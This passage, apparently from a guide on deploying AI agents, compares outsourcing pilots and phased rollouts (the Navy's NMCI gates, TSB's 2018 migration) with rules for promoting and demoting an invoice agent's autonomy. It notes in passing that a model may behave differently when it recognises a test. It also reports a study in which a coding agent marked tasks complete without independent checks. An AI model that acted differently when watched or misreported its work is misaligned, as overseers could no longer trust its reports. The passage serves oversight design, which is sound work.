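A pilot also needs a limit on the number of attempts. An agent that makes errors on 0.5% of invoices has a 22% chance of processing 300 without an error, but if the developer can try three times with the same agent, the chance of at least one error-free run rises to 53%. If the developer changes the agent between attempts, the count should restart at zero, because the earlier results describe different software.

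All these figures assume that errors are independent, but software errors often aren't. An agent that misreads one supplier's layout will probably misread it every time. If the 3,000 invoices come from only 30 suppliers, the evidence is equivalent to between 30 and 3,000 independent trials, which puts the upper limit on the error rate between 10% and 0.1%.

The figures also depend on the checkers catching every error. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean invoices show that the error rate is probably under 2%, rather than under 1%. The limit applies only to the mix of invoices in the sample. If 30 of them were in foreign currencies, the company knows only that the error rate on foreign-currency invoices is probably under 10%.

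### Why small invoices say little about bank details

An agent can approve thousands of small payments without ever changing a supplier's bank details. The number of trials *n* for that action is then zero, so the approvals put no upper limit on how often the agent would make errors when changing bank details.

The company could add bank-detail changes to the pilot, but it would still see very few forged requests. Suppose it receives 20 genuine requests a month and two forged ones a year. A three-month pilot would include about 60 genuine requests and most likely no forgeries. To show that the agent accepts fewer than 1% of forged requests, the company would need 300 of them, which would take 150 years to arrive.

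The company would have to write its own forgeries and try them in a sandbox. That is well worth doing, but the 3/*n* rule is a poor guide to the result because it assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. A fraudster can keep changing the letter until one version works and then reuse it. If the agent refuses 300 test letters, the company has learned that the agent resists the tricks the testers thought of. No pilot of a practical size can justify letting the agent make these changes alone, so the company needs a safeguard outside the agent, such as a call to the supplier on a number already on file.

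An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so a good sandbox result is weaker evidence than an equally good result in ordinary use.

### How payment can distort a pilot

The Cabinet Office compares three ways to pay for a pilot and doesn't recommend one for every case. Paying a separate price for the pilot keeps the costs visible and makes it easier to stop afterward, but leaves the client with most of the financial risk. Paying the supplier's costs plus a margin rewards the supplier for letting the pilot run long. Alternatively, the supplier can absorb the cost and recover it through the price of the full contract.

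This last arrangement gives the supplier a strong reason to make the pilot succeed and finish on time, but also a reason to cut its scope, length or scale, since every extra week reduces the supplier's profit. The client then learns less about how the full service will run and may still pay for the pilot later through a higher price.

The developer of an AI agent has a second reason to want a small pilot. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of processing 300 invoices without an error, but only a 5% chance of processing 3,000 without one. A developer that isn't sure of its agent will therefore prefer the short test even if the longer one costs it nothing.

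The low-paid pilot from the economic theory keeps weak suppliers from bidding, but it makes this problem worse because the supplier loses money for as long as the pilot lasts. The client can get both the screening and the evidence only if it chooses the pilot's size and sample itself and writes them into the contract. The invoice company might prefer to pay the normal fee of $5 an invoice, since a test on 3,000 invoices would then cost $15,000, less than a third of one month's bill.

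Free trials deserve the same suspicion. The Cabinet Office warns departments that accepting one can weaken their commercial position, and advises them to define their own tests instead of following a supplier's offer.

A developer can also run the pilot with a more expensive model or setting than it will provide later. This is easier than what a supplier would have to do, which is assign its best people to the pilot. Zapier, for example, ranks each model at its best effort level, so a deployer that chooses a cheaper level shouldn't expect the same score. The contract should name the model version and settings used in the pilot and require the same ones afterward.

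### Leaving after a pilot, and common mistakes

If the client can't end the contract after a pilot, the pilot is only the first part of the rollout. The Cabinet Office tells departments to consider whether they need a right to terminate at the end of the pilot, either because it failed or because they changed their minds, for instance after a change in policy. The contract should also settle who bears the costs, whether the work goes back to the department, and what help the supplier must give. In the health education example, the department can use a break clause if the pilots miss their service targets.

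Switching off an agent is easier than ending an outsourcing contract, but somebody still has to process the invoices the next morning. If the company has already reassigned its clerks, its right to terminate is of little use.

The Cabinet Office ends its guidance with eleven pitfalls from its own experience. The right-hand column gives an invented example of each for the invoice agent.

| Pitfall | In the invoice pilot |
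|---|---|
| Leaving testing out of the original plan | The rollout date leaves no time to fix what the pilot reveals |
| Ending the test early | The company planned for 3,000 invoices and stops at 300 |
| Unclear or overambitious objectives | Nobody has decided whether accuracy or speed matters more |
| Unclear evaluation criteria | Staff argue afterward about whether a wrong account code is an error |
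| "Analysis paralysis" | Managers delay the rollout to test every rare type of invoice |
| Letting the scope of the test grow | Halfway through, someone lets the agent answer suppliers' emails |
| Changing a contract that already covers the rollout | The developer wants a higher fee per invoice after the pilot |
| Underestimating the work of scaling up | Two clerks handled the pilot's exceptions, and nobody plans for more |
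| Leaving intellectual property unsettled | The developer keeps the instructions that the clerks helped to write |
| Prejudging the outcome | The manager who announced the rollout also grades the pilot |
| Wrong forecasts of volume | The pilot ends before the year-end rush |

Two of these mistakes are stopping the pilot too early and running it too long. A team that has found the main problems will want to stop, but the Cabinet Office says it should let the test run its course because more may appear. A nervous team will want to keep testing, although no pilot can cover every situation. The company can guard against both mistakes by fixing the number of invoices in advance.

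Scaling up is the hardest of the eleven to plan for because some problems appear only at full volume. Two clerks may be able to handle ten exceptions a day, but a hundred a day may create a backlog that delays payments, however accurate the agent is. The Cabinet Office therefore suggests considering a phased rollout even after a successful pilot.

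## Transition phases: moving the work in stages

After a successful pilot, the client's own staff are still doing most of the work. The transition moves it to the supplier, and the hardest thing to move is often knowledge that nobody has written down. Contracts differ in the details, but a common sequence has five steps. Suppose a company is handing its payroll to a supplier:

1. **Documenting the process.** The client's staff write down how they run the payroll, including exceptions such as unpaid leave, and list every system they use. The manager responsible for payroll confirms that the description matches what people really do.
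2. **Shadowing.** The supplier's staff watch the client's staff at work and ask questions. The client's payroll team signs off when the newcomers can explain the process back to them, exceptions included.
3. **Reverse shadowing.** The supplier's staff run the payroll while the client's staff watch and correct them. The same team signs off when corrections have become rare and minor.
4. **Parallel running.** Both teams calculate the same month's pay separately, and the client pays people from its own figures. A finance manager signs off when the teams can explain every difference.
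5. **Release in steps.** The supplier takes over one site, one share of the volume or one task at a time. Each step has a gate, and ideally someone outside the transition team decides whether to go on.

ISO's outsourcing standard has the same general order. Parallel running is expensive because the client pays for the same work twice, so managers of a late project will be tempted to shorten it. Release by site is common in government. Indiana, for example, moved its welfare applications to a supplier region by region (the section on service levels covers the contract).

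### The Navy's gates

In October 2000, the US Navy hired Electronic Data Systems (EDS) to replace thousands of separate computer networks with a single one, the Navy Marine Corps Intranet. The contract was worth up to $6.9 billion. The Navy paid a fixed price per "seat", which typically meant a computer with its software, network connection and technical support, and planned for more than 400,000 seats.

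The Navy regarded this as a routine service contract, but Congress saw a major purchase that needed gates. Rozier (2002), in *An Analysis of Current and Proposed Oversight Processes*, lists the limits that Congress set on orders:

| Gate | Total seats the Navy could order | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60,000 | Tests still to come |
| May 2002 | 160,000 | Tests at the first sites |
| Early 2003 | 310,000 | Service levels on 20,000 seats, and an assessment by the Navy's operational testers |
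| Final gate, as planned | 411,000 | More tests once 85% of the network was in place |

The Navy and the Defense Department argued for weeks about how hard the tests should be. Defense officials wanted the full testing that weapons systems get, while the Navy said this would cause delays. In September 2001 they settled on lighter tests under the department's supervision, according to Route Fifty's *NMCI will undergo independent tests* (2001). The deal also raised the initial limit from 42,000 seats to 60,000. Two officials from outside the Navy and EDS signed it and later made the decisions at the gates: John Stenbit, the department's chief information officer, and Michael Wynne, a senior purchasing official.

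For the first tests, EDS picked seats at random and worked through everything the person in each seat needed to do, such as ordering a part. After problems such as wrongly matched printers, the network "eventually passed" all 69 tests at the first site, a Navy officer said in Nextgov's *NMCI passes first tests* (2002). It's reasonable to fix a new network and retest it, but a pass after several attempts is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, as it is in a pilot.

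On May 3, 2002, Stenbit and Wynne let the Navy order 100,000 more seats after tests of security, reliability and interoperability (whether the network worked with other Defense systems). EDS had by then taken responsibility for about 49,000 seats, according to Route Fifty's *DOD gives Navy OK to expand NMCI use*. Only about 4,000 of those seats, or 1% of the planned total, were running on the new network (Musich, 2002, *NMCI Making Headway*).

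Nextgov's *NMCI gets green light* (2002) lists three doubts that Stenbit raised while approving the order, all of which proved justified. He wasn't sure that the system for monitoring performance was mature, that the Navy could cope with all its old software, or that EDS could install seats much faster.

The old software caused the first problems. By July, more than half the users at the Naval Air Systems Command needed two terminals, one for the new network and one for programs that didn't yet run on it. A House committee warned that the Navy was ordering seats for more places before solving this problem, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers again balk at NMCI* (2002). The Navy had done the documentation step badly, relying on an outdated software inventory and greatly underestimating how many programs it had to move.

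### Two different answers at the second gate

To pass the next gate, EDS and the Navy had to review a month of service levels after the network reached 20,000 users. They also needed an operational assessment showing that the performance data were accurate, according to Nextgov's *Service level review complete* (2002).

The Navy's testers assessed the network in September and October 2002. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, summarized their assessment in an annual report, under the title *Navy Marine Corps Intranet (NMCI)*. The testers had only partial data, because some features weren't ready and the data collection was immature. They found that the network met 6 of 16 critical requirements and had 72 major deficiencies.

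Stenbit nevertheless approved another 150,000 seats in early 2003. He was satisfied that EDS had met its service levels on a test group of 20,000 workstations, according to Route Fifty's *Earning DOD's approval, Navy awaits Congress' OK on NMCI* (2003).

Both findings could be correct. The service levels covered things like help desk response times and network uptime. The testers also asked whether the network supported people's work, which it can fail to do even if it never goes down.

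Another possible explanation is that the service-level figures were wrong. The testers returned in late 2003 for a full evaluation involving about 26,700 people doing their normal jobs. DOT&E called the performance data that EDS had collected "incomplete and significantly flawed". This doesn't prove that the 2002 figures were also wrong, but they described the same network, and Stenbit had already doubted the monitoring system.

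EDS had a strong interest in expansion. It paid all the up-front costs and would start to recover them only after it had installed most of the seats and met its performance targets, according to Washington Technology's *EDS gets green light for more NMCI seats* (2003).

### Did passing the gates predict good service?

The 2003 evaluation found six major problem areas, including security and customer support, and only minor progress on them since the 2002 assessment. According to DOT&E, 14 of the 31 major deficiencies from that evaluation were still open in August 2005.

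The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, then assessed the whole program in *Information Technology* (2006). After about six years and $3.7 billion, the network had met neither of its two strategic goals, which were to give the Navy better information than its adversaries and to encourage new ways of working. It had met only 3 of the 20 performance targets linked to those goals. The Navy had written a plan in 2000 for measuring progress toward the goals but never carried it out, because it gave priority to installing seats and checking the contract's service levels.

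EDS had mixed results on the service levels. In March 2006, it met the target for resolving users' problems on 91% of basic seats but only 48% of mission-critical ones. About 74% of users were satisfied, against a goal of 85%, and the Navy counted users as satisfied if their average score was at least 5.5 out of 10. Commanders gave the service an average of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 3. About 303,000 seats were working by June 2006, although the Navy had planned for at least 412,000 by 2004.

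The Navy disputed this assessment and called the network a strategic success. GAO replied that a program should count as a strategic success only if it meets its strategic goals, which seems right. AFCEA, a military communications association, was also more positive than GAO. Near the end of the initial contract period, it reported that about 95% of the seats first ordered were in place and that the network appeared to be working as planned, despite users' complaints.

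The testers' 2002 report was a much better guide to the following years than the decision to pass the gate. One reason is that the gate relied heavily on service levels, which didn't measure whether the network served the Navy's purposes. Another may be the choice of sites. The testers worked mainly at naval aviation sites, but some of the unhappiest customers GAO met were at shipyards, which depend on specialized repair software.

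The gates still did some good. Congress had separately barred EDS from moving more than 60,000 seats to the new network until the Navy completed an operational test, and EDS had moved 57,091 when Stenbit approved the larger order. This cap kept most of the Navy's staff away from the early problems. Without any gates, the same faults might have reached several times as many people.

### TSB's single weekend

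TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved most of its operations to a new computer platform over one weekend in April 2018. It had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 and was still using Lloyds's systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, and Sabadell's technology subsidiary, SABIS, built the new platform and would run it afterward.

TSB did move some services early, including cash machines, card payments and the mobile app. When it published an independent review of the failure, TSB (2019) pointed out that its board also had the results of nine rehearsals and early moves and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. But 1,600 people are equivalent to about 0.03% of the bank's customers, so the pilot could reveal little about how the platform would behave under a full load.

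Some of the early moves had already led to outages, slow recovery and missed service levels, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022). TSB regarded these warnings as expected dips and assumed that the platform would mature in time. An internal audit of the services already running also failed to make clear that they were technically simpler than those still to move, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022).

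On April 18, only one day after testing ended, the board considered a 972-page memo with a recommendation to proceed, statements from each business function that it was ready, and opinions from the bank's risk and audit teams.

SABIS had vouched for its own readiness in a letter two weeks earlier. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the letter and the confirmations from SABIS's suppliers were partly statements of good intentions rather than facts about completed work. TSB relied on the suppliers' confirmations without checking whether SABIS had examined them critically.

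The most damaging gap was in the tests. The platform had two data centers that were supposed to share the work, so that customers wouldn't notice if one failed. TSB planned to test them running together, but SABIS proposed testing just one, and TSB's technology staff agreed. They decided this informally, without documenting it or taking it to the board, because they considered it purely technical. The two centers turned out to be configured differently, although their specifications were identical. The Financial Conduct Authority thinks the planned test would probably have found the fault.

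TSB moved the data successfully, with every account balance correct to the penny. But many customers couldn't use online or mobile banking, and their calls and visits overloaded the phone lines and branches. TSB couldn't return to the Lloyds platform. The bank took until December to get back to normal, received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in compensation.

The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in total, after a 30% discount for settling. The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 (*Final Notice*, 2023).

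The independent review by the law firm Slaughter and May concluded that the platform wasn't ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS wasn't ready to run it. The board had asked some good questions but failed to raise certain "common sense challenges", according to extracts in Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration report finds*. TSB's board disagreed with parts of the review and said the evidence it had at the time pointed to readiness. That evidence probably did, but much of it came from people responsible for delivering the project.

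Computer Weekly reported that IBM, which TSB brought in after the failure, described how another financial firm had handled a similar migration. That firm ran several trial migrations and reversed them, then opened the platform to the project team, then to staff, then to selected groups of customers, and later to everyone. If TSB had moved customers in smaller groups, it might have met the same data-center fault while most of them were still on the old system. It would still have needed a test at full volume, because a small group can't overload a call center.

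### Choosing the steps for an agent

An agent's scope can grow in the same ways as a supplier's. The invoice company could add departments, increase the share of invoices the agent handles, raise the payment limit, or allow a new kind of action. It should change only one of these at a time. If the company raises the limit to $5,000 and adds foreign-currency invoices in the same week, and errors then double, it won't know which change to reverse.

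EDS had to move whole Navy bases, so the early evidence came from whichever bases went first. The company's software can instead send the agent a random 5% of invoices from every department, which makes the early results much more representative. Small steps also cost the company almost nothing, because nobody has to install equipment or hire staff.

Large steps also take almost no effort, which is dangerous. EDS needed months to install thousands of seats, which gave users time to complain. But a manager can raise an agent's payment limit in a minute, before anyone knows how the previous step went. If suppliers typically take six weeks to report a missing payment, two weeks without complaints at the new limit are weak evidence that the agent is paying correctly. The company should therefore set a minimum time for each step, based on how long it takes to discover errors.

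**Tests at realistic volume** matter as much for an agent as they did for TSB. The company's 10,000 invoices a month come to about 500 per working day, but if a third arrive in the last two days of the month, the agent has to handle almost 1,700 a day. To keep up, the company might run several copies of the agent at once. If a supplier emails the same invoice twice, two copies could each pick it up and approve it. A test with a single copy wouldn't reveal this problem, however many invoices it included, just as a test of one data center couldn't show that TSB's two centers were different. The test should use the same number of copies and the same connected systems as the live service, at the busiest rate the company expects.

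The person who signs off should not gain from proceeding. The developer is paid $5 an invoice, so it earns more as the agent handles more. The finance manager may have promised savings that depend on the rollout. The head of internal audit would be a better choice, provided nobody judges them on the speed of the rollout.

The Navy's experience shows that independent approval isn't enough. Stenbit had no stake in EDS's revenue, but he relied on service-level figures of doubtful accuracy and approved expansion despite a poor report from the Navy's own testers. His three doubts were well chosen, but he approved the order while they were still unresolved. Whoever approves an expansion needs independent evidence, such as a random sample of invoices that auditors have checked themselves. It also helps to write down beforehand which findings would block the next step, as formal promotion criteria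 do.

### What an agent keeps from the transition

Shadowing and reverse shadowing work because people learn from them. If a clerk explains to a supplier's employee that one haulage firm always includes tax in its prices, the employee will probably remember it next month and tell a colleague. By the end of the transition, the supplier's team knows many things that were never documented.

An agent may not retain the corrections it receives during a transition. A clerk could correct the same mistake on fifty invoices, and the agent could make it again on the fifty-first, because correcting an answer doesn't by itself change the agent. For the correction to last, someone has to add a rule to the agent's instructions, save a note in a memory that the agent consults, or train the model on the corrected examples. The company should decide before the transition starts who will do this and how often,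 or it will pay for months of supervision without improving the agent.

Unlike an employee's memory, a lasting correction reaches every copy of the agent at once and isn't lost when someone resigns. But mistaken corrections spread the same way, so if the clerk is wrong about the haulage firm, every copy will now get that firm's invoices wrong.

Each lasting correction also changes the agent that the company tested. A new rule about tax might fix one supplier's invoices and spoil another's, so the company should rerun its set of old invoices after every change. Clients can usually assume that an outsourced team that has learned something new can still do everything it did before, but the company can't assume this about an agent.

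## Rules for promoting and demoting an AI agent

Defense officials opened the Navy's second and third gates about nine months apart and debated the evidence for each. An AI agent can produce hundreds of results a day, so several researchers propose replacing much of that debate with a rule. An agent becomes eligible for promotion to a higher autonomy level when its record meets stated conditions, and it loses that level automatically if its record gets worse.

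### Counting corrections

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, give one of the most explicit rules of this kind. Their agent has a separate level for each skill, and each skill moves through four states:

1. **Observe-only.** The agent studies how people do the work and produces no output.
2. **Sandbox.** The agent drafts outputs in isolation, and a supervisor reviews all of them.
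3. **Draft.** The agent's outputs go into the live process, but only after a person approves them.
4. **Autonomous.** The agent acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

Each of the four steps in the invoice example adds a skill, and the agent can be in a different one of these states for each skill. It might choose account codes on its own, draft approvals for payments of up to $500, and practice on larger payments in the sandbox.

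A person can move a skill from observe-only to the sandbox after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on how often people correct the agent. The deployer divides the agent's outputs on one skill into consecutive windows of equal size and calculates a correction rate for each:

ρ(*W*) = corrected outputs in window *W* ÷ all outputs in window *W*

The agent moves up one state only if all of these conditions hold:

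- **Improvement:** ρ(*W*ₜ) < ρ(*W*ₜ₋₃). The rate in the latest window is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- **Low rate:** ρ(*W*ₜ) ≤ τ, where τ is a limit that the deployer chooses.
- **Quality score:** if the deployer has a validated way to score outputs, a set share of the window's outputs must reach a minimum score. Without one, this condition drops out.
- **Authorization:** a person explicitly approves the promotion, and the system records it.

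Corrections also help improve the agent. The system stores each one as an example that steers later outputs, and may eventually use them to train the model. This is one way to keep an agent from repeating a mistake that a clerk has already corrected fifty times.

### A promotion decision with invented figures

Suppose the invoice agent is in the draft state for account codes. A clerk checks every code, each window contains 200 invoices, and the limit τ is 3%.

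| Window | Codes corrected | Correction rate | Within the 3% limit? | Lower than three windows earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8% | No | No earlier window |
| 2 | 10 | 5% | No | No earlier window |
| 3 | 8 | 4% | No | No earlier window |
| 4 | 4 | 2% | Yes | Yes (2% against 8%) |

After the fourth window, the agent is eligible to choose codes alone. If the company also had a scorer and required a 95% pass rate, at least 190 of the 200 codes would have to pass. The finance manager must still authorize the promotion and might refuse because the sample contained no year-end invoices.

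Another good reason to refuse is that the four windows take less than two days, too little time for many errors to come to light. Other schemes set minimum times. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive promotions. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) requires at least two, four and eight weeks.

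Under the improvement condition, an agent that needs no corrections in any window can never qualify, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. The company could fix this by waiving the condition for any agent that has stayed under the limit for four windows in a row.

The rule also lets some weak agents through. An agent whose true correction rate stays at 4%, above the limit, would still meet both correction conditions by chance in about 25% of windows. As with a pilot, repeated attempts raise its chance of passing, so it would probably become eligible within its first week. Requiring the agent to stay within the limit for three windows in a row would be much stricter, since this agent has only about a 3% chance of doing so in any given three.

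A low correction rate may also mean that clerks have stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this and recommend seeded checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests another warning sign. If reviewers approve more of the agent's work unchanged while people later have to undo more of it, the agent shouldn't get a promotion.

Finally, the formula gives every correction the same weight. One of the four corrections in the last window might be for a $20 stationery bill and another for a $50,000 machine that the agent recorded as office supplies. The Cloud Security Alliance deals with this by requiring no critical incidents as well as a good average.

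### Automatic demotion

Weber and Taneja make demotion much easier than promotion. The system demotes a skill without waiting for a person if the skill's correction rate exceeds a set limit or its inputs look too unfamiliar. The second trigger can act before anyone finds an error, for example when the first invoices arrive from a newly acquired foreign subsidiary. To regain the level, the agent must meet all the promotion conditions again, including a new authorization.

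The demotion limit should be higher than the promotion limit. If both were 3%, an agent with a true rate of 2% would be demoted by chance in about 11% of windows. A demotion limit of 5% would reduce that to about 0.3%.

Automatic demotion requires someone to keep measuring the agent's error rate. Once the agent chooses codes alone, nobody corrects them, so the recorded correction rate falls to zero even if the agent makes many mistakes. The company would have to keep checking a random sample, perhaps 200 of the roughly 2,500 invoices it receives each week. Even with this check, if the true error rate jumped to 8%, the agent could make about 200 mistakes before the week's results triggered a demotion.

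*HAIF* adds some demotion triggers that don't depend on an average. The agent moves down immediately after a critical error, and any team member can demote it without formal approval. It also moves down if the team no longer has enough people to check its work. If one of the invoice company's two reviewing clerks resigned, the agent might lose a level even if it had made no more mistakes.

A demotion can apply to only part of an agent's work. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes a design for agents that repair computer networks, in which an agent's level of autonomy drops only for the category of incident where its failure rate is too high.

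### What Weber and Taneja tested

Weber and Taneja ran a small proof of concept with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. One AI model gave professional advice based on an expert's published material, and another graded the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as whether they offered a clear next step. The average grade was 0.717 with ordinary retrieval of relevant passages and 0.957 after the system had turned the expert's material into explicit guidance on method and style.

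When the topics became unfamiliar, the average fell to 0.930 and the grade for offering a clear next step fell to 0.770. The system then switched to a method that combines several candidate answers, which brought the average back to 0.957.

This is modest evidence that such a system can detect and correct a drop in quality, at least as judged by another model. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. More importantly, the experiment didn't test the promotion rule. The grades are for answers that no person had yet reviewed, so they include no correction rates, and no skill was promoted or demoted. We still don't know whether an agent that meets the conditions for promotion will work well alone.

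### Promotion on proof

Judging a large change to a computer program takes much longer than judging an account code, which a clerk can do in seconds. In *Soei* (2026), Khan and Kumar K S of Intel therefore look at whether the agent has independent proof of what it says it has done. They studied 45 real sessions in which a coding agent worked for one developer.

In an estimated 23% of the episodes in which the agent edited code, no independent check followed the last edit. The agent also marked 322 tasks complete after editing, and 58% of them had no such check in between. The true rates could be higher or lower, because the software missed tests that the developer ran outside the agent but counted failed checks as proof.

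Khan and Kumar K S propose five levels for coding agents, each with its own evidence gate:

| The agent may | Main evidence before the agent gets this level |
|---|---|
| Suggest code | None |
| Edit files, with approval | A correct record of which edits succeeded, and a report to the user of unverified work |
| Edit and hand back work without approval of each step | Proof or an explicit warning for every claim, and no leaked passwords or keys |
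| Work with other agents that build on its output | Proof for at least 95% of completed tasks, and a record of every hand-off |
| Merge and deploy code unattended | Signed records of where each change came from, and tests that confirm the result |

An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one class of task and lose it automatically if later tests or live results got worse. Only 42% of the completed tasks in the study had proof, far below the 95% that the proposed gates would require. Khan and Kumar K S built the software that records the evidence, but not the part that would enforce the gates.

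The same idea would also work for the later steps of the invoice example. If the agent reports that an invoice matches a purchase order, the company could count the claim only when the purchasing system confirms the match.

### Promotion on better safeguards

In the scheme that Zheng and colleagues describe at ExxonMobil, a risk assessment sets an agent's level, so an agent can move up without any change in its record. If even the lowest level is too risky, the team has to redesign the application.

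The risk depends partly on the safeguards around the agent. The company could start its drilling-data agent as an adviser, then let it act under supervision as the tools for undoing bad repairs improve. It could do the same for parts of the oil-field assistant's work once automatic checks are good enough. This seems sensible, because a better way to reverse payments reduces the harm from the invoice agent's mistakes, just as a lower error rate does. But the scheme has no numerical rule for promotion and relies on reviewers to judge the risk.

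### A ceiling that good results cannot raise

A rule based on the agent's record has a weakness that better statistics can't fix. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, point out that the evidence often comes from the same sessions that benefit from a promotion. A fraudster could send the company hundreds of small, honest invoices to earn the agent a higher payment limit, then send a large false one.

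Zhang and Zhang accept that performance can widen an agent's permissions, but only beneath a fixed ceiling. If *B* is the set of effects that the user has allowed at most, and *P*′ is a proposed set of permissions, the agent gets only what the two have in common:

*P* = *P*′ ∩ *B*

The system can always reduce *P*. It can expand *P* when the agent meets the evidence conditions, but only a new grant from the user can change *B*. If the company sets *B* to account codes and payments of up to $5,000, the agent can't gain permission to change bank details, however accurate its record.

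The paper proves that the agent's protected actions stay inside *B* if a monitor checks each one, correctly limits its effects, and is beyond the agent's control. An agent can still do a lot of harm inside *B*, and the paper doesn't measure how the scheme performs in use.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) presents a prototype with a similar ceiling. The agent can ask for more authority, but it can't decide whether its own evidence is good enough or raise the ceiling. Evidence must be valid and applicable to current conditions. For example, if a company starts buying abroad, a test on last year's invoices is still valid, but it no longer shows that the agent can handle the invoices the company now receives.

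The prototype is a trading agent with a simulated broker. Its ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the evidence from normal markets justified orders of up to $10,000 without approval. The agent itself didn't change, but when the simulated market entered unfamiliar conditions, the system stopped it from trading for real and let it propose only practice orders of up to $1,000. The system restored the old permissions when conditions returned to normal.

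Shajari also tested an order that the system had approved before a demotion but not yet sent. The software rejected it before it reached the broker. The invoice company would need the same protection if its agent approved 100 payments in the morning and was demoted at noon, before the payments went to the bank at five. Shajari describes how gradual promotion from a low starting level could work but didn't test it.

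### Which designs people have used

| Design | Scope of a promotion | Use or testing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Small test of answer quality, with no promotions |
| Khan and Kumar K S | One class of task | Measurements from 45 real sessions; gates only proposed |
| Zheng and colleagues | One application, or a workflow within it | Two deployed agents, with levels set by judgment |
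| Zhang and Zhang | Any permission below the ceiling | Mathematical proof only |
| Shajari | Each limit or permission separately | Simulated trading, with reduction and recovery but no gradual promotion |
| Cloud Security Alliance | The whole agent | One account from an unnamed healthcare team |

The healthcare team's agent came closest to following a promotion rule in ordinary work. For two weeks it only read and summarized data, and then it began proposing actions that people had to approve. The team approved more than 95% of its proposals unchanged. The Cloud Security Alliance presents this as a success, but its account ends before the most important promotion, when the agent would act without approval. Of these designs, only ExxonMobil's has governed named, deployed agents, and it relies on a formula less than the others do.

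### Finer than a contract gate, and easier to bend

These rules can be much more fine-grained than the gates in an outsourcing contract. While the Navy's officials approved orders for 100,000 seats at a time, the invoice company can promote its agent for domestic invoices under $500 without changing its other permissions.

An organization can also collect evidence for the next step before taking any risk. While the agent approves small payments alone, it can draft approvals for larger ones, and the clerks' corrections will show how well it would have done. EDS, by contrast, couldn't demonstrate its service on a seat until it had installed one.

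Reversing a promotion is also faster. In Shajari's benchmark, recalculating an agent's authority took about four millionths of a second. Most of the delay comes from noticing that something has gone wrong.

The biggest disadvantage is that the deployer sets the thresholds alone. In an outsourcing contract, the client and supplier negotiate them. The supplier will resist an impossible target, the client will resist a lax one, and neither can usually change the number without the other's consent. A manager who wants an AI agent promoted this month can raise the limit from 3% to 5% the same day.

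The published numbers are of little use. Weber and Taneja suggest comparing windows three apart, but give no values for the limits on the correction rate. The Cloud Security Alliance wants accuracy above 95% before an agent acts on its own, which would still allow almost 500 errors in a month with 10,000 invoices. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) calculates an agent's level from a weighted score for trust, stability and risk, but its weights and thresholds are design choices that haven't been calibrated against real results.

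A deployer can derive a more defensible limit from its own costs. Suppose a clerk's check costs $2 and catches every mistake, and a wrong account code that gets through costs $60 to find and fix. Checking every code is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 2/60, or about 3.3%, so a limit of 3% is reasonable. If a wrong payment costs $1,000 on average, the limit for payments should be 0.2%, which is far too low to measure with a window of 200 invoices.

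The company should also make it hard to change the thresholds without anyone noticing. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), each skill's level is stored in a file that the agent can read but not edit, and every change leaves a record. The company could store its thresholds the same way and require the head of internal audit to approve any change.

### Does success on one skill count toward another?

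The Cloud Security Alliance promotes an agent as a whole, although it still limits which actions the agent may take. Most of the other designs promote it separately for each skill or task. In one example from *The Agentic Company OS*, a sales agent decides on its own whether a caller is a promising customer, but on the same call it can only draft contract terms, and nobody sends the draft.

The case for separate records is strong when two skills fail in different ways, as choosing account codes and changing bank details do. Shajari similarly argues that in trading, good analysis doesn't show that an agent can safely place orders, and success with practice orders is weak evidence of what will happen when real orders move the market.

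Some skills overlap, however. An agent that misreads invoice totals will make mistakes in both coding and payments, so a long clean record in coding is some evidence about payments. The company could reasonably use that record to let the agent skip the sandbox and start drafting payment approvals. It should still require a separate record on payments before letting the agent approve any alone.

Failures on one task should affect an agent's autonomy on other tasks more readily than successes do. If the agent starts misreading totals on coded invoices, the company should check its payments immediately, since a needless check costs only $2.

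A low error rate across a broad category can also hide a high error rate on one type of task. In the last window of the worked example, all four corrections might concern foreign-currency invoices. If the window contained only ten such invoices, the agent got 40% of them wrong, though its overall error rate was only 2%.

Very narrow categories create the opposite problem, because evidence accumulates too slowly. At 20 bank-detail changes a month, one window of 200 would take ten months, and the four windows needed for a promotion would take more than three years. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an action may be so rare that even a spotless record can't justify wider autonomy. The company should then keep requiring approval instead of relying on evidence from an easier skill.

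Keeping a separate record for each skill can also hide the danger of combining skills. An agent might do well at adding new suppliers and approving payments of up to $500. If it holds both permissions, one forged email could lead it to add a fake supplier and then pay that supplier. Zheng and colleagues rated their drilling-data system as more capable than any agent inside it, because the agents together could carry out a plan that none could manage alone. A deployer that grants permissions skill by skill therefore needs a list of the combinations that no single agent may hold.

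## Service levels and service credits

When a provider misses a target, an outsourcing contract usually reduces the provider's fee through service credits, whereas a demotion rule removes one of an agent's permissions when its error rate crosses a limit. How well service credits protect the client depends on what the targets measure, how large the credits are, and what else happens after a miss.

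### How a service level is built

According to official guidance, British government departments can use the UK Government's *Model Services Contract* (2025) as a template for complex services that will cost more than about £20 million. Its rules on targets are in *Schedule 3 (Performance Levels)* (2025), which the Home Office has adapted for one of its own contracts.

A service level starts with a metric, such as the share of the time that a computer system is available. The contract sets a target for the metric and a period over which to measure it. In the template's example the target is 99%, and the supplier collects more "service points" the further it falls short:

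| Availability in the period | Severity | Service points |
|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | Target met | 0 |
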